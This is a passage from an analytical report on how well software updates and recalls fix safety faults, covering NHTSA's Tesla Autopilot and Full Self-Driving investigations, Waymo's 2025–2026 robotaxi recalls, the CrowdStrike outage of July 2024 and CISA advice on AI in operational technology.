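Crashes per month appear to have fallen after the remedy, from about 17 to between four and five, but the two figures are not really comparable. The first is based on the 216 crashes of these types that NHTSA counted in roughly the last year of its earlier analysis, and the second on the 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the remedy. The later count was preliminary, some reports had probably not arrived, and many cars did not receive the update until partway through the period.

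To tell whether the remedy worked, NHTSA asked Tesla in a letter of 6 May 2024 for weekly mileage on Autopilot, with separate totals for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked how many owners had turned on the single-pull setting, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe Tesla had much analysis showing that the changes would improve safety.

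Tesla may have had such an analysis, but the public cannot check. Its first reply arrived on the deadline, 1 July 2024. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for the whole reply, so NHTSA published none of it. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 4 September to send the attachments to its answer about the updates outside the recall (NHTSA, 2024).

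NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early October 2026. If the query is still open, it has lasted longer than the investigation that led to the recall. Tesla can change the software in 2 million cars within months, but NHTSA has apparently needed more than two years to judge whether one change was enough. Tesla may well have changed Autopilot again in that time, which would make the effect of the original remedy harder to isolate.

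### Faults that software can fix without the driver's help

Software updates are more convincing as remedies when the fault is in the car itself. In early 2025, Tesla recalled about 376,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars that could lose power steering, which made the wheel hard to turn at low speed. Tesla dealt with the underlying voltage problem through a software update that did not depend on drivers believing or doing anything differently. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its engineering analysis in June 2026.

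"Actually Smart Summon" lets an owner move a parked car short distances by phone. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in January 2025, after some cars crashed while using it. NHTSA's closing document, dated 3 April 2026 and quoted by Electrek, covers about 2,585,000 vehicles, 159 incidents and 97 crashes. Less than 1% of millions of sessions led to an incident. Most of the cars involved hit parked cars, garage doors or gates, and no one was hurt.

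Tesla responded with updates that improved how the cars detected obstacles and recognised when snow or condensation was blocking a camera. NHTSA closed the case "with manufacturer Over-the-Air (OTA) updates". That is some evidence that the updates worked, since officials reviewed them and saw no need for a recall. But NHTSA also cited the low frequency and severity of the incidents, so it might have closed the case even if the updates had helped only a little.

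Unexpected braking took much longer to resolve. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 vehicles in February 2022, after 354 complaints of cars braking suddenly with nothing in their way. The investigation covered 695,000 vehicles by the time NHTSA announced its closure on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

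NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. That is a judgement about how dangerous the braking was, and does not by itself show that Tesla's software updates had fixed it. When NHTSA closed the case, it said it had not concluded that there was no safety defect, and that it could act again if circumstances warranted. It attached the same caveat to the Summon case.

These cases also show how much NHTSA depends on its sources of information. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 owner reports in the braking investigation. In the Autopilot investigation, only 12 of the 467 relevant crashes appeared in owner complaints, while 421 appeared in the crash reports that makers must file or in the news. Owners notice when a car brakes for no reason and are likely to complain, but drivers who have stopped paying attention usually do not see that as a fault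 in the car. Without mandatory crash reports, NHTSA might have taken much longer to recognise the Autopilot problem.

### What an update can do about drivers

Tesla's remedy added new warnings to nearly every recalled car, but a warning works only if the driver notices it and responds. Someone who has used Autopilot for years without an accident may dismiss a larger message. None of the five changes altered the name "Autopilot", which NHTSA thought misleading. A software update also cannot easily undo what people have learned from advertising, from friends and from driving thousands of miles without incident.

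Software can still limit what drivers can do. The one-week suspension does this, but only after repeated lapses. Tesla could also have made the single-pull setting permanent, so that an accidental override would always slow the car. A stronger step would have been to restrict Autopilot to controlled-access highways, where Tesla said its steering was meant to be used. The driver in Warrenton then could not have used Autopilot on a road with cross traffic. The driver might still have hit the trailer, but a person who has to steer is more likely to be looking ahead.

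With that restriction, owners would have lost a feature they had paid for, and if Tesla was right that Autopilot made all kinds of roads safer, some people would have crashed without it. The published averages could not settle that claim, but Tesla had the mileage data to examine it road by road. Without better evidence, it would have been reasonable to restrict Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for until the company could show that drivers used it safely elsewhere.

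### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA is now investigating a more capable Tesla system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires a driver to supervise. In the Autopilot investigation, the agency had separately counted 75 crashes, one of them fatal, involving a test version of this system. The newer investigation concerns collisions in reduced visibility. NHTSA opened it as a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

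Tesla has updated the software that detects poor camera visibility. NHTSA (2026) plans to find out which cars have the new version, which are compatible with it, how well it recognises poor visibility and what information it gives the driver. The agency will also examine six recent incidents that may be related. Compatibility matters because some cars may need new hardware, as some older A320s did, in which case an over-the-air update would not be enough.

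Even on compatible cars, a warning about poor visibility leaves the driver to take over when the road is hardest to see. Blocking drivers from starting Full Self-Driving in thick fog would instead protect those who ignore warnings. It would help less when a car enters fog at speed with the system already running, because the software would then have to slow the car early enough for the driver, or the car itself, to avoid whatever is ahead.

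## Waymo's school bus, flood and freeway recalls, 2025 and 2026

Tesla's software updates could not make owners watch the road. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, doesn't have this problem because nobody in its cars is supposed to drive. It also owns every car, so its staff can read the logs, choose the roads and weather in which the fleet operates, and install new software on every car within days. Recalls should therefore be at least as able to make up for gaps in testing at Waymo as anywhere else.

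Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. It repaired some faults quickly, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes after Waymo installed software meant to prevent both.

### The school bus regression

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and it has swung out its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

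Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo had already designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted the actions of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

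This was a regression. Earlier releases had the same features for priority vehicles, but the cars did not behave like this until the predictions changed. Regression tests would catch such a fault only if they covered scenarios seemingly unrelated to the change and ran long enough. If a test ended once the car had stopped for the bus, the faulty software would have passed.

Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Waymo found this through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often, identified the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo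 installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November.

The repair took eight weeks from the first known event, and installation took only 12 days of that. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

Waymo could perhaps have returned to the software it used before 20 August, as airlines did with the A320. It did not explain in its report why it wrote a new version instead. Going back might have removed the fault sooner, but it would have removed any safety improvements in the August release too.

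On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which had been running the corrected software for more than three weeks. Waymo had filed an earlier recall even longer after releasing the corrected software. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025) covered 1,212 vehicles with software older than a release of 7 November 2024.

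When a company repairs its own fleet before filing a recall, the recall does not speed up the repair. It is still useful because the company has formally declared a defect and described a remedy, and NHTSA can later investigate whether that remedy worked.

### More violations after the repair

NHTSA had started investigating in October 2025, after a news report about an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near students getting off, and turned left around the bus.

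Most of the known violations happened in Austin, Texas. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district knew of 20 cases since the start of the school year, while Atlanta's schools knew of six. On 20 November, three days after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, the Austin district asked it to stop operating there during the hours when students get on and off buses. A district spokesman said that Waymo refused, and that by 1 December it had received its 20th citation of the school year, after claiming to have fixed the problem. The district's total does not show how many of the 20 violations came after the hotfix was installed.

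The total suggests that the August release was not the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the regression, leaving at least eight of Austin's 20 not attributed to it. The hotfix also changed other parts of how the cars behaved around school buses, which suggests that Waymo's engineers knew of further weaknesses.

The district was asking for an operating restriction that would have protected children even if the hotfix did not work. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business each school day in part of one city. Pausing service at those hours for a few weeks to check that the repair worked would have been worth that loss, even if some passengers had travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

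Almost a year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, put the number of vehicles at 2,895. NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

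NHTSA's statement is compatible with a partly successful repair. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the hotfix. Nearly a year then passed before the query, including about nine months of school terms. If the cars had encountered buses equally often throughout, and the repair had cut the rate of violations by three quarters, slightly more than half of the violations would still have happened after it. A larger fleet would have added to the later count. Even so, a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and a repair that leaves violations at a quarter of their earlier rate has not removed it.

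Waymo's reply also implies that citations continued until about March, more than three months after the hotfix. The lack of citations since then does not prove that the problem is fixed, because a citation requires somebody to see and report the violation, and few school buses run in the summer holidays. Still, several months of term without a citation would be a real improvement for a fleet that received 20 in one city within a few months.

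NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. If they had the same cause as the earlier ones, the hotfix did not work, but Waymo may have repaired the regression if other faults led its cars past school buses. To judge how much the cars had improved, NHTSA would need to know how often they encountered stopped buses, and its December 2025 letter asked Waymo for that number for each car. Waymo's logs should make that number much easier to get than the Autopilot mileage NHTSA requested from Tesla.

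### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down makes sense for a large puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

Waymo had no software repair ready, so it restricted the fleet the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and Waymo had filed it by 1 May. In a version of its report dated 6 May, which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

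NHTSA marked Waymo's filing "Remedy Not Supplied" in its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report. A carmaker can thus declare a defect before it knows how to repair it. Waymo was right to do so, because waiting for a finished repair would have kept the defect out of the public record without making anyone safer.

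A restriction like this works only if Waymo can predict which streets will flood. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Every affected car had been under the restriction since 20 April. Either Waymo had failed to predict some of the floods, or cars were also at risk on slower streets that the restriction did not cover.

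Pausing the whole service in a storm avoids both problems, though it leaves passengers to find other transport. That is usually acceptable for a taxi company, but the commanders who considered withdrawing Patriot batteries from Iraq had no comparable alternative.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Construction zones are difficult for driverless cars, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains. The cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and roadworks can make a map wrong overnight. The software must then interpret cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures. Remote staff can help in uncertain situations, but they may not be able to respond quickly enough at freeway speed.

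Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five more times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

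The Phoenix cars had failed to recognise signs for planned closures. Near San Francisco, the software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Improvements aimed at the Phoenix failures therefore did not prevent the different kind of failure near San Francisco. Elliot Slade was a passenger in a car that drove through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. He told CBS News that he had expected to die. The car eventually left the freeway.

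Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Because the cars share software, when one enters a closure, the next is likely to do the same before an engineer has examined the first mistake. A company that watches its fleet closely could limit this by sending every other car around a closure as soon as one has entered it.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. It started installing new software on 16 June, the day before it filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the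 return to July. The last cars received the update on 29 June.

The return began only nine days after the first installations. Waymo's report contains no test results for the new software, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence for it was. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would have needed to test the software in 3,000 realistic construction zones without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars would enter fewer than one in 1,000 such zones. It could have run these tests in simulation if the simulated closures resembled real ones, including those with badly placed cones.

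In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo responded that day by changing its operating conditions so that its cars would meet fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through lanes closed off with cones. Waymo said that none of the 11 incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

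Despite those 11 incidents, the June update may have made Waymo's cars less likely to enter a closure. Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin since the spring, so its cars may have met many more closures, and without a count of them, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the update helped. But it clearly had not made the cars safe enough around road workers, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

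### The California order

On 11 November, two days after the last of these incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two incidents. In one, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. CBS News reported that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures for the May incidents.

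The DMV can act before an accident because a driverless taxi company needs its permission to operate. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. Waymo now has to show that its cars are safe on freeways. The DMV restricted Waymo although no one had been hurt in the freeway incidents it cited, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash.

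The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of stricter rules on 28 April. Since 1 July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported that the DMV can respond to repeated or severe violations with "incremental enforcement actions", up to suspending or revoking a company's permit.

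A freeway ban is one of the milder steps. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, lost its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver, according to a background paper for the California Assembly. Waymo kept its permit and kept operating on ordinary streets. The ban seems proportionate, since the closed-lane incidents all happened on freeways, which Waymo could stop using immediately.

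The order applied only in California. Waymo chose to suspend freeway driving in its other markets too, and Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among them. The company said it would continue testing freeway driving with specialists behind the wheel. Engadget reported that Waymo could do this testing outside California.

The suspension makes some journeys longer and more expensive. It may also shift some risk, because surface streets have junctions and pedestrians that freeways do not, and some passengers will switch to taxis with human drivers. Over a few months, these drawbacks are probably smaller than the danger to road crews from cars that have repeatedly entered closed lanes, though they would matter more if the suspension lasted for years.

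### How quickly Waymo restricted and repaired its fleet

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, both reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The first, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers, it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and Waymo had so far only kept them off freeways. The recall still had no final remedy on 30 November.

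The second recall, 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes how a Waymo stopped for an officer, then passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo sent out a correction between mid-September and 6 November.

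The table shows how long the corrections took, counting from the earliest event that Waymo linked to each fault.

| Fault | Earliest event | Operating restriction | Repair installed on every car | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on too early at school buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | After 8 weeks | 10 December 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | In April, and again on 19 May | After 11 weeks | 17 June 2026 |
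| Driving into flood water | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development when Waymo filed | By 1 May 2026 |
| Moving off after losing sight of a police officer | 8 May 2026 | None reported | After 26 weeks | 19 November 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Partial on 6 November, then all freeways | Not ready by 30 November | 19 November 2026 |

Waymo could restrict its fleet within a day, but a repair took at least two months, even though the company owned every car. Waymo spent most of that time understanding the fault and writing and checking new software, and remote updates do little to shorten that work. In the two cases with no reported restriction, the cars kept operating with the fault for 8 and 26 weeks.

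The restrictions were often too narrow at first. Waymo limited driving near likely floods in April but had to pause service in two states in May. In November it reduced its cars' exposure to freeway closures, and three days later three cars entered closed lanes. After each incident, the company had a good idea of what had gone wrong but could not reliably predict what else might. It would be safer to start with a broad restriction, such as a ban on all freeway driving, and relax it as engineers learn where the cars can operate safely. Passengers would lose some service that later turned out to be safe, but other road users would face less risk in the meantime.

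### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. In December 2025 the company claimed a fivefold reduction in crashes that cause injury and a twelvefold reduction in those that injure pedestrians. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo's pedestrian figures are based on 170 million miles without a human driver. The company provides more than half a million trips a week.

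That is enough driving to learn a good deal about injuries. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about 130 reported injuries over 170 million miles. If Waymo's cars were involved in a fifth as many, or about 26, luck could not explain the difference. Human drivers would be involved in only about two deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

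The accuracy of Waymo's claimed reduction depends on the comparison with human drivers. Waymo makes this comparison itself and says its benchmarks are statistically comparable. A fair benchmark has to match the cities and types of road where the cars drive, and correct for minor crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, so independent checks are important.

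In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company was also putting more cars on the road. The analysis is useful evidence that Waymo was growing without its cars becoming more dangerous per mile. It cannot confirm that they are five times safer than human drivers, because it compares Waymo only with its own past.

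Crash rates also leave out most of the events behind these recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus regression or the autumn freeway incidents, so neither would have raised its crash rate. The danger of passing a stopped school bus may show up in that rate only when a child steps into the road.

A CNN analysis in June 2026, described by Scripps News, found hundreds of incidents in which driverless taxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called the problems largely isolated and said that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful. Both accounts could be true, because Waymo provides half a million rides a week. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, there would still be about 50 dangerous rides every week.

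The 170 million miles also cover many software versions and kinds of road. Waymo drove most of its early miles on ordinary streets and did not carry passengers on freeways until November 2025. A good record on city streets is weak evidence about freeway construction zones, and years of safe driving by earlier versions could not have shown how the August 2025 release would behave around a school bus.

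A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still have a defect that deserves a recall. Suppose that human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and Waymo's cars injure 20, one of them a child hit because of a faulty update. Without the fault, the cars would be 81% safer than human drivers instead of 80%. That hardly changes the overall figure, but the company could have prevented the child's injury with a repair or a restriction and still provided nearly all of its service.

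The comparison with human drivers matters more when regulators are deciding whether to stop the whole service. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, taking all its cars off the road would probably lead to more injuries, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. That is a strong argument against grounding the fleet, as the FAA eventually did with the 737 MAX, but a much weaker one against keeping the cars off freeways until they can reliably recognise a closed lane.

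## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the limits of rollback in infrastructure

Waymo could repair its fleet remotely because a car with faulty driving software can still receive an update. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US computer security company, sent out a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which it could then no longer repair remotely. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But some of those that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

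The faulty file contained detection rules that engineers had written, not a machine-learning model, although CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, does include such models. The case matters for AI because airlines, hospitals and emergency services had all installed Falcon, and CrowdStrike could change it on all their machines at once. Organisations that rely on an AI model from a shared supplier accept a similar risk.

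### How the file passed its tests

Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can observe and block almost anything, but an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates Falcon by either releasing a new version of the sensor or sending small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content.

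CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to sensor version 7.11, released that February. This version added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for this type of rule, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. If a rule needed the 21st input, the sensor would try to read past the end of the list.

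The tests missed this because every test rule, including the 12 fixed cases in the automated tests, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing one. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the new rule type passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released the first rule of this type that day and three more in April, and all four worked.

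One of two new rules released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that checks rule files before release, compared the rule with the definitions file, which listed 21 inputs, and passed it. The mistake was in the definitions file itself, so this comparison could not have found it. A second check adds little if it shares the first one's error, which is also Butler and Finelli's point about programs written by separate teams.

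The sensor also lacked a bounds check, a line or two of code that would have stopped it from reading a 21st item in a list of 20. Loading the new file on a single test computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike instead relied on the March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules. By July the new rule type had been in service for more than four months, but no released rule had used the 21st input, so the earlier rules' success did not show what would happen when one did.

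Outside certification did not cover the file either. CrowdStrike submits each new sensor version to Microsoft's certification programme, which tests it with the rule files current at that time. Later files reach customers without going through the programme again. CrowdStrike describes these files as configuration data, not code, which is technically correct, but the data determined what the code did. A regulator that approved the software around an AI model and ignored later changes to the model's weights would leave the same gap, because weights are also data that determine what the software does.

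### No staged rollout for rule files

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, installing them on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, before making them available to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to rule files, which went to every eligible machine that was online. A hospital that had put off the newest sensor could still receive the faulty file if its sensor was version 7.11 or later. Falcon's machine-learning models came with new sensor versions, so CrowdStrike released them more carefully than the rules that caused the crash.

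CrowdStrike could probably have held this update back for a day with little harm to customers, because it described the update as part of its regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Security companies have more reason to hurry with a rule against a new attack, which is most useful before the attack spreads. Even in an emergency, the first stage of a release could have been short, because a computer with the file crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

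Over the 78 minutes, the file brought down an average of about 109,000 computers a minute, so even if a company had noticed the problem and withdrawn the file within ten minutes, a million computers might still have gone down.

This fault was also unusually easy to detect, because a crashed computer stops reporting. If an update made Falcon miss slightly more attacks, every machine would keep running, and the company could widen the release without noticing the problem. A developer could likewise miss that an AI model gives slightly worse advice after retraining. A staged rollout can catch such a change only if the developer decides in advance what to measure at each stage and how bad a result would stop the release.

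### Repairing computers that could not connect

CrowdStrike quickly restored a sound earlier version of the file, as Airbus did with the A320's software. But mechanics could reach each A320 on the ground, whereas CrowdStrike had to send the file over the internet to computers that kept crashing. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before it had downloaded the good file. A technician then had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Some machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key.

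Accounts differ on how many machines needed hands-on repair. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) says that every affected computer required manual access. But *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker recovery at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. ECU Health recorded 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. Most of the crashed devices recovered when staff restarted them after the correction was available, presumably because they stayed on long enough to download it. Another 729, or about 8% of those that crashed, needed hands-on repair.

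If the same share applied worldwide, technicians would have had to repair about 700,000 computers by hand. One health system is a weak basis for that estimate, but even a small fraction of that number was more than most support departments could handle quickly.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining shortfall was within normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did was probably lower on both dates.

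ECU Health's servers show how an organisation can make rollback easier. Many of the servers that delivered its patient records load a clean stored copy of their software every time they start, so once that copy had the corrected file, restarting them was enough. Servers without this feature needed the safe-mode repair. An unstaffed pumping station could similarly keep an older, tested version of its control software on site, so that it could restore that version without relying on the network or the failed software.

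### Hospitals, flights and emergency services

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash, put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the organisations that buy CrowdStrike's products run critical services.

Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks, so they could measure the outage as it happened. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of 1,098 affected services, they classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

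The scans show whether a system responded to requests from outside, but not whether doctors had another way to get the information or whether any patient was harmed. Some failures would have happened on an ordinary day. The study counted 128 failures on 19 July in the connections that hospitals use to share health records, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks, so the update almost certainly caused most of them.

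Tully and colleagues give less detail about other sectors. They report that airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide and that the outage disrupted emergency services in several countries, but they do not count the emergency calls affected. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that United Airlines was still warning customers of delays the next day.

ECU Health kept its hospitals running, partly by luck. The update arrived just after midnight local time, when few people were using the records system, so some of its servers were idle and did not crash. Nurses could also give medicines with the help of mobile phones the company had handed out a few months earlier. If the update had arrived at ten in the morning, the same staff would have had more failed machines to repair and more patients waiting.

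### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis on 6 August 2024, with a correction for each failure it had found. The table lists the main ones.

| What went wrong | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The code supplied fewer inputs than the definitions file listed | The tool that builds the sensor compares the two numbers | In use from 27 July |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | A bounds check | Written by 25 July, due on existing sensors by 9 August |
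| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests use specific values in every field | Done for all existing rule types by 6 August |
| The validator passed a rule that needed a missing input | A check against the inputs the sensor really supplies | Due by 19 August |
| New rules went to every machine at once without individual tests | A test of each rule, then release in stages | In place by 6 August |

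CrowdStrike also let customers choose when and where they receive rule files, and it hired two outside firms to review its code. The timings come from the company.

Most of these changes guard against the same mistake or a similar one. The staged rollout is probably the most valuable, because it can limit the damage from a mistake nobody has thought of. Giving customers control also helps, but each must then decide how long to go without protection against new attacks. A hospital with few technical staff may keep the default setting.

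### AI in power stations and waterworks

The computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed mostly handled information. Operational technology, by contrast, is the hardware and software that control physical machinery, such as the valves in a water treatment works or the generators in a power station. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary advice on using AI in such systems.

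CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concentrates on machine learning, including large language models (LLMs), which generate text. Operators of physical plant typically use machine learning to predict when equipment will fail or to detect unusual readings, while companies mostly use LLMs in their business offices. CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they are unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

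The agencies advise operators to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware but do not run the plant. The AI system should move to the live plant only after "sufficient" testing, and testing should continue there. This sequence is sensible, and CrowdStrike skipped its equivalent when it released a rule without loading it on a test machine. But the agencies leave each operator to decide how much testing is sufficient. They also recommend continually refining models with new data from the plant, so the operator has to keep repeating the tests.

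CISA distinguishes between AI that recommends actions and AI that directly controls equipment. Engineers can review a recommendation like any other proposed change before acting on it. With direct control, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so the agencies want operators to limit its use without a human in the loop. They suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a separate sensor's reading conflicts with the model's output. The sensor gives that person independent evidence, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mostly lacked.

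The agencies also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps every day, wrongly reports one healthy pump in 500, and catches every real fault, of which there are ten a year. Staff would get about 730 false alarms a year and ten real ones, and would soon learn to ignore the model. (The figures are invented.)

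Every process that uses AI should have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA wants operators to set thresholds for the switch, such as a drop in the model's accuracy, and to include in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace the model. It also suggests negotiating contracts that let the operator, rather than the supplier, turn AI features on and off. Operators should also ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier, according to CISA. An operator with those terms could keep the plant running if a supplier sent out a bad update or withdrew its model.

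The agencies use a fictional company to show how a business might assess an AI project, in this case a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. For wrong predictions, they list only the risk of replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, particularly if the company had cut back regular inspections because it trusted the model. Because the company is fictional, the example provides no evidence about how often such models fail in real plants.

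### When hundreds of cars stop at once

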